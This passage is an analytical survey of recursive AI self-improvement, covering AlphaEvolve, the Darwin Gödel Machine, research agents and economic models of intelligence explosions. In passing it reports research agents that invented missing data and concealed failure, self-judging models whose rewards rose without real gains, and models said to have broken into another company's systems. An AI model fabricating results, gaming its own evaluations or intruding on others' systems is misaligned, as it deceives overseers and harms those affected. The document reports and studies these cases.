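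Proof was possible there because the properties of a quantum circuit follow from mathematics. Whether a change will make a language model better at research depends on how a trained network behaves, which nobody knows how to derive from axioms.

### Programs that compete for a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, uses a score to judge the changes it makes to programs. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple first program and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system maintains a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the results, and the system builds the next generation from the programs that scored well.

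AlphaEvolve has produced some of the best evidence that AI can improve AI development. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, so an AI system had helped to train its own successors faster. But the gain was small, and engineers would need about 69 successive gains of that size to halve the training time.

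Other results are more varied. According to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to about 75 percent of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it in roughly 20 percent. It also found a way of allocating work that freed 0.7 percent more computing power in Google's data centres. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers had put one of the system's circuit designs into the company's next AI chip, and that the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing computer memory, when similar work had taken people months. Google has an interest in reporting success, but its own engineers can easily check whether a routine runs faster.

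People still decide what counts as better. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer writes the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator before the search begins. This preparation can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The evaluator must also be quick and use little computing power, because it may have to score thousands of programs. An engineer can time a routine in seconds, but she may have to train a language model to learn whether its new design is better.

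The language model may contribute less to the gains than people think. Chen, Wang and Qu describe experiments in which a better search procedure made up for a smaller model. If much of the gain comes from the search, a better model will not necessarily produce a proportionate improvement in the next round.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people need. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple coding agent made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, their system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. That agent analyzes its own failures, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can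 still edit code.

The system usually picks agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. This matters because a poor version can lead to a good one. In one run, scores fell twice along the line of agents that led to the best agent, and recovered each time.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. These changes also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 percent of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

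The language model never changed, and people chose the benchmarks and set the rules for picking agents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits what their system can achieve, and they left retraining the model for future work. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result fell short of the best private systems.

Later projects have relaxed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is.

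An intelligence explosion requires an agent to become better at making improvements as well as at programming. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, since editing an agent's code is a programming task. They support this with a second experiment, in which the original agent made all the modifications but was never modified itself. The gains soon tapered off, whereas they continued in the version where agents modified themselves.

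That comparison is useful, but it leaves a gap that *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found across the field. In a self-modifying run, the improver and the agent it works on change together, so a better result might come from either. A researcher could separate them by giving an early and a late improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then seeing which produced the better successor. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only four made this one. Among the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22 percent checked the results of two or more full repetitions. Most claims of recursion are therefore untested, though they may still be true.

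### Training on answers a computer can check

Unlike AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the language model's weights. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and further training makes text like the successful attempts more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with the improvement in coding and mathematics that many users noticed in early 2025.

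The model produces its own training text, so nobody has to write out worked solutions. But someone must supply a way to check its solutions, and usually the problems as well. If the model never solves a problem, training has no correct solution to reinforce. The model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which training then rewards if only the answer is checked.

Some researchers let a model judge its own work instead of using an outside checker, but this often goes wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. When models also write their own problems, they may settle on a narrow range of problems that earns rewards and stop learning.

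Researchers disagree about whether a model can train on its own output indefinitely. Pessimists point to experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own text lost the rarer material from their original data and then degenerated. Optimists reply that engineers can prevent this by mixing in real data and filtering what the model writes. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that a system does degrade if it receives no outside information, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody knows how much outside information is needed.

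In the most striking recent result in their survey, a system called A-Evolve-Training ran the later training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human intervention. People had set the objective and the range of permitted changes. Within those limits, the system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs and used the results to select which changes to keep. After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs without any gain on the external test, and it began to count a high internal score against a candidate. Its developers claimed only that this was the first public report of an autonomous run of this kind at that scale.

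Salvaggio doubts that such gains will spread, because a model that gets better at tasks with checkable answers may not get better at the other things it would need to improve itself. He concedes that code is checkable and central to the hopes for self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research consists of work that a computer can check.

### Agents that run the research

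Language-model agents can already do much more in a research project than write code. The most ambitious systems read the literature, choose hypotheses, run experiments and write a paper. One such system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers that its makers submitted to an ICLR workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the makers withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that peer review is a weak test. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

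They devised a more demanding test based on papers that two groups of researchers had written for NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. The team gave each research question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful processors and the web. Researchers from both groups then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

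They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, debugging their machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. But the agents showed poor judgement. The one working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

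Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. The result is good evidence about how agents performed in mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about the limits of the approach.

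Other research agents have had problems with honesty. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a test of seven leading models in which the only correct response was to admit failure. The models did not admit it in 34.2 percent of cases, and all seven invented data when some was missing. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their own agents and found no significant cases. Their agents gave up attractive claims readily, perhaps too readily. It would be dangerous to base self-improvement on an automated laboratory that sometimes invents data, because each system would inherit its predecessor's mistakes.

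### Whether research judgement can be learned

The agents' failures raise the question of whether AI can learn good research judgement, which divides researchers more than any single algorithm does. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected good ideas to be the harder part to automate. Good judgement may be hard to train because the feedback is slow. One machine can run a ten-minute test of a program about 50,000 times in a year, but a research project can take two years to prove its worth.

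People also learn judgement from slow feedback, so slow feedback alone cannot prevent an AI system from learning it. People learn partly from supervisors and reviewers, who comment long before the field has judged the work, and an AI system could do the same. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them to train agents. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the researchers' own early ideas, which suggests that the agents had less trouble finding a direction than testing it properly and knowing when to abandon it.

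But nobody yet knows whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers also listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. In another test, SoundnessBench, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. Chen, Wang and Qu report that the models were consistently too optimistic to serve even as a first filter.

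Chen, Wang and Qu also argue that better reviewers would solve only half the problem. Reviewers can judge proposals, but someone must still think of questions worth asking and notice when a question is no longer worth answering, even if work on it keeps scoring well. Chen, Wang and Qu know of no measure of that ability. Published papers are an imperfect source for learning it, because journals and conferences prefer positive results and most abandoned projects leave no record.

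How much agents' poor judgement matters for self-improvement depends on where progress in AI comes from. If most of it comes from thousands of small gains that engineers can measure, such as a faster routine or a better mixture of training data, then agents with poor judgement could automate most of it. Systems like AlphaEvolve have already begun to automate such work. If progress depends instead on rare ideas such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, the same agents could work for years without producing the next one. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at frontier laboratories is of each kind.

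### Objections to language models

Some critics think language models are the wrong foundation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), the article that quotes him, also reports that over three quarters of respondents to AAAI's survey that year agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

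This is the best-known evidence of a majority against the means claim, but it is narrower than it seems. Scaling up means using the same methods with more data and computing power, so a researcher who expected success after one or two further inventions could agree with the majority. The means claim also requires less than general intelligence.

Respondents answered before the end of March 2025, when training on checked answers was only beginning to spread and Google had not yet announced AlphaEvolve. The "current approaches" they had in mind may not include some of the methods of late 2026. But nothing since has shown the majority to be wrong. The best results have been on tasks with clear scores, and the agents' failure at open-ended research fits the doubts respondents had in 2025. About half of the respondents to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 still expected to need a fundamental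 breakthrough. That share is lower than in the 2025 survey, but they answered a different question, so the difference doesn't show that opinion has moved.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Recent results partly support him. AlphaEvolve and the quantum-algorithm agents both pair a language model with a conventional program that checks its work exactly, and self-improvement goes wrong most often when there is no such program. But the ideas in these systems come from the language model, so the results are also evidence that language models have something to contribute.

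Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney made a more basic objection in July 2026, after the head of OpenAI announced that the singularity had begun. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, they point out that a language model's weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and were unchanged afterwards. To make a model smarter, people must start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. Models may help with parts of the work, but always within a process that people started.

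This is largely right about the products on sale, but it is a weaker argument against recursive self-improvement, because the loop can run from one model to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and a model with fixed weights can contribute by helping to train its successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine also more than doubled its score using a frozen model. Fixed weights are also partly a choice. Chen, Wang and Qu describe research in which models update their weights during use.

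The point about human initiation is stronger, because people set the goal in every system described above, including the one that managed its own training for weeks. It is less clear how much this would slow an acceleration, since a person who starts a process and chooses its goal doesn't have to take part in each later step.

Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that a machine could "surpass" human intelligence. In their view, human intelligence is inseparable from a living body with needs, and people and machines cannot be ranked on the same scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, which is a good reason to distrust a single score for intelligence. But the possibility claim does not depend on such a score, because it is only that machines can surpass people at AI research. A machine could do that without having a body or being able to do everything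 a child can.

### Has the argument moved to algorithms?

Research on self-improvement has certainly grown. In the main search by Chen, Wang and Qu, the number of papers rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. But nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their full collection study improvement against a fixed outside test, which a researcher can work on without any opinion about a singularity. Only 60 of them, about 5 percent, are mainly about theory, limits or safety, though the choice of search terms affected that proportion.

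Investors are also funding particular methods. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, published in August 2026, reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research, beginning with its own AI designs. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The founders and investors in such companies, a small and self-selected group, have in effect stopped arguing about whether self-improvement is possible.

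Not all the critics limit their doubts to language models. LeCun's disagreement is about algorithms, since he denied only that larger language models would be enough and left other routes open. Many of the AAAI respondents may hold the same view. But Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever", and he did not restrict this to language models. Riemer and Peter's argument about bodies and needs would apply to a Gödel machine as much as to ChatGPT.

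Some theorists have also proposed limits on self-improvement of any kind. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a mathematical result that a system cannot enter a more powerful class of computation through any finite number of changes to itself. This still leaves room for large improvements. A laptop and a supercomputer belong to the same class in this sense, so a system could become vastly faster and more useful without leaving it. A second result matters more in practice. It holds that a learning system degenerates if its share of outside information shrinks towards zero, so even an excellent algorithm would need a continuing supply of facts from experiments, users or the physical world, and these take time to collect.

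So the claimed shift has happened among the people who build these systems, but only partly in the wider debate. A new method might satisfy LeCun, but it would not satisfy critics who reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. Nor would it satisfy those who accept that machines can improve themselves but expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last.

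## The dispute over whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

An AI system that improves itself gets better at AI research, but the remaining improvements may become harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty. I. J. Good and the philosophers who followed him argued about this mostly by analogy. Economists have since reduced much of the question to two unknown numbers, which they try to estimate from the history of AI and other technologies.

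### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers divided Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into premises, so that a sceptic would have to say which one was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

- There will be AI.
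- If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
- If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers qualified each premise by noting that war, a ban or lack of interest might stop people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems. He also allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on the method engineers use. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Other methods can't be improved in this way. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't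 refine the method to produce a genius. Copying a brain is also limited, because even a perfect copy of an average brain would have only average intelligence.

The third premise of Chalmers's argument describes the intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If every later machine does the same, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and thought it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It needs to hold for only one type of system, and it doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred generations might be enough.

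Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. He answered that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people can design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. He added that machines could make up for some diminishing returns by thinking much faster than people.

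The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers thought the argument didn't need this assumption, because any ability that helps produce more of itself would be enough to start an explosion. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities would then explode only if they improved along with programming, and Robin Hanson doubts that they would. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks that a machine could learn from mathematics and code. If he is right, an explosion might be confined to AI research and a few neighbouring fields.

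A different difficulty comes from the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that intelligence in this sense is capability per unit of input, and that the inputs include training data, computing power and built-in knowledge. A company that trains a more capable model by using three times as much data has not necessarily produced a more intelligent one by this definition. A series of increasingly capable systems might therefore involve no self-amplifying intelligence, and could end when the company ran out of data or chips.

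An intelligence explosion is still possible under Chollet's definition, although the definition excludes much of the past progress in AI as evidence for one. A system that found ways to train its successor with less data and computing power would be raising intelligence in roughly his sense. Most current models of an explosion assume gains of this kind.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes how fast they would improve after that. Most advocates expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, so many advocates assume faster growth. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. *Recursive Self-Improvement*,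 an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Past growth is not enough, because fast growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to data on the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

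He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking for them. A billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

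The semiconductor figures still leave room for progress to speed up. An eighteenfold fall in productivity means that companies needed 18 times as much research to keep chips improving at the same rate, or a little over four doublings of effort. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Ideas did get harder to find, but if research effort had grown as fast as chips improved, progress would have become much faster. However, the spending also paid for equipment, so a larger workforce alone might not have had the same effect.

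Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If a process has ten equal parts and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, the last part still takes as long as before, so the whole process goes only ten times as fast. Such a limit would rule out Bostrom's numbers. But AI research at ten times the speed would still make a decade of progress in a year, which most people would call an intelligence explosion.

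Physical limits will eventually stop any intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that the best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts matter less if the explosion comes from better software running on the same chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things engineers have improved. Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

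This objection depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. But advocates of the singularity can't simply choose the scale that favors their view. The useful measure for self-improvement is how much faster a better system can do AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

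Thorstad's reply to the Turing example is more convincing. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is poor evidence about the hundredth generation of a self-improving machine. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Chalmers therefore gave too little evidence for his thesis. But Thorstad has not shown that progress would slow down, because progress can speed up even as research productivity falls if the workforce grows quickly enough.

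### How returns to research decide the outcome

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the current version more simply, as whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality.

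To answer this, economists borrow an equation from the study of innovation. Let S be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The speed at which software improves is then

dS/dt = c × L^λ × S^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The number λ (lambda) measures the return to labour. If it is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. If it is 0.5, they do only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate of software:

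growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, the growth rate halves every time software doubles in quality.

As long as people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does all of it, L depends on the software. A company that makes its models twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. Putting S in place of L, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into c, gives

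growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues compare λ with β using their ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

In the following example, λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. The third column gives the extra labour researchers would need to make the next doubling as fast as the last. In every row, the doubling supplies 100 percent more labour.

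| r | β | Extra labour needed | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 138% | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 59% | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4 |

When r is 0.8, the extra AI researchers are too few to offset the growing difficulty, so software keeps improving but each doubling takes about 19 percent longer than the one before. When r is 1, the two effects cancel out and software doubles every six months.

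When r is 1.5, there are more than enough extra researchers for the work, so each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. The total time is 6 + 4.8 + 3.8 + 3 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that period, so some limit has to interrupt the pattern before it ends. The tenth doubling would take about three weeks and leave the software roughly a thousand times as good as at the start.

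The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and β is one third, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last and the whole series lasts about 55 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold of 1 but otherwise gives different values.

### Estimates from past research

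Researchers can estimate r from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty. r then equals the number of times software doubled for each doubling of the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison with data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. It found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort grew, which would put r above 1.

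Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who measured labour by the number of different people who had published papers in a field. Such estimates measure progress by training efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. For three subfields of AI research, their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals were wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

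Chan and colleagues used the averages of the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate after full automation. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates, this takes about 17 months. At that rate, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

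The result requires software to become more than 350 times as good without reaching a limit. It also depends on an unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would get about 2.6 times as much done, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months to reach. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and progress would not accelerate. Keeping r the same seems more reasonable, because r is the ratio of λ to β, and that ratio is easier to estimate from a steady historical trend than either number alone. Still, the calculation is fragile, since the answer changes from 23 months to never depending on whether r or β is held fixed.

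Chan and colleagues discuss several other reasons why the estimates could be wrong, the most important being that computing power grew rapidly in the same years. Some ideas, such as the transformer design, bring large gains only to models trained with a lot of computing power. A researcher who credits all of this progress to ideas will overestimate what more labour could achieve with the same chips. People disagree about current progress for the same reason. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to its fast-growing spending on computing power.

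Other errors would make estimates of r too low. Most leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for AI agents. They also count all researchers equally, though a genius may be impossible to replace with any number of mediocre ones. If better software produces better researchers as well as more of them, the workforce could grow faster than the equation assumes. The number of authors is also a poor measure of labour, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

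Even a precise estimate would describe only the past. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later. Economists have tested the equation mainly on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, but software in these calculations doubles every few weeks. The evidence makes acceleration after full automation plausible, and perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but an r below 1 would not be surprising.

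### Computing power, data and time

The equation's only input is labour, which might be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test, AI models used an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. Even the lowest figure, two million, is far more than the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ.

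Two million researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that whether this need would prevent an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose an idea can be trusted only after a test that uses 1 percent as much computing power as the company's largest training run. The tests must then grow as that run grows. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the largest run more powerful to the same degree and so raises the standard the tests must meet. In this case, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible.

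If small experiments are enough, the limit largely disappears. Researchers already use very small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and AI systems that do research might learn to do this better. But some ideas fail only at a large scale, and nobody has published data on how often this happens. Of the four limits that Chan and colleagues discuss, this one seems most capable of stopping an explosion before it starts.

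Training data could also run short. By one estimate, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly from about 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training on checked answers has partly made up for this, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need a new approach before it can learn efficiently from few examples. AI research is among the easier fields to get data for, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Learning biology would require results from slow and expensive laboratory work. A data shortage might therefore do more to limit which fields an intelligence explosion covers than to prevent one.

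Tasks that AI can't do create the bottleneck that Thorstad described. The economist Luis Garicano gives an example from medicine in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but patients would still have to wait through years of clinical trials. If people have to do a tenth of the work in AI research at their usual speed, the research can go at most ten times as fast. But this limit rises quickly as automation spreads, reaching a hundred times when people do only a hundredth of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three co-authors in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

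Large training runs take time however clever the researchers are, and the longest now last three months or more. A company can improve a finished model through further training, or find ways to reach the same level with a shorter run, but nobody knows the limits of either method.

### Can the cycle keep getting shorter?

Long training runs are a problem for the equation itself, because it assumes that researchers can use every small improvement immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next. Toby Ord of Oxford University studied the effect of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the length of one full cycle the generation time.

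Ord proved that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many cycles of self-improvement fit into that time. Infinitely many fit if each cycle takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example of machines that double their own speed. Even a small fixed gain from each cycle would then add up without limit. But if every cycle takes at least a week, a year contains at most 52 of them, and progress stays finite however large the gain from each cycle.

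Ord thinks the generation time very probably has a minimum. Some cycles are short, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, but he expects the gains from these to run out quickly unless the model behind the agent also improves. He describes an explosion that would start at today's pace and speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the cycle. Once the cycle could get no shorter, progress would settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some upper limit. In the example with r = 1.5, the fourth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run. If each run brought exactly one doubling from then on, progress would stop accelerating and software would become 16 times as good every year.

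Progress could also keep accelerating if each cycle took the same amount of time but each generation brought a larger gain than the last. Ord therefore thinks a successful loop would naturally produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. He does not find this reassuring, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

Chan and colleagues also reject infinity as unrealistic, so they and Ord disagree less about the outcome than about how long the continuous equation remains a good approximation. At the tenfold pace Chan and colleagues calculate, software would double about every two weeks. A company that still needed three months to train each generation would have to achieve six or seven doublings in a single training run. That is conceivable if its AI researchers have had three months to collect improvements, but it is far more than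 any company has done. The calculation is easier to believe if most gains come from further training of existing models, which takes less time.

### How strong the loop would have to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, focuses on whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips, whereas Ord asks what shape an explosion could take. The two conclusions are compatible, because AI could reach the point where it sustains its own acceleration and later be limited by Ord's minimum cycle time. Chan and colleagues, citing the paper's analysis, say that newer systems are probably getting close to that point.

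The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam thinks a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement is much further away. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that make human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. He expects AI eventually to improve itself without human help, but estimates that the present loop has a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, so it would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all above 1, and their intervals go no lower than 0.38. These estimates are far from Naam's, though the two scales may not measure the same thing.

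Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each side expects extra AI labour to achieve. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents solve many problems faster than one agent but help much less with harder problems, where the gains quickly diminish and may stop altogether. In the equation, this means a low λ. If a company's research workforce becomes a thousand times as large, it does a thousand times as much research when λ is 1, about 32 times as much when λ is 0.5, and only about four times as much when λ is 0.2. A lower λ also reduces r. In the example with r = 1.5, halving λ would reduce r to 0.75 and turn the explosion into a slowdown.

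Chan and colleagues support a high return to labour with a thought experiment in which companies have only a tenth as many researchers. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is believable, but it concerns removing people from a team of thousands and may not apply to adding millions. Naam's evidence is also limited, because it comes from agents working together on one problem, whereas a laboratory could assign its agents to thousands of separate problems. It also concerns more copies of the same model, and a self-improving system would produce better models too.

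Garicano and the economist Alex Imas also think an explosion is unlikely, mainly because of cost. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has needed more research spending than the last. They concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam could change his mind if someone found a way for agents to cooperate on hard problems, which would raise λ. That wouldn't resolve Garicano and Imas's objection, which is about β. Both objections are about how much progress each cycle brings, whereas Ord's is about how long the cycle takes.

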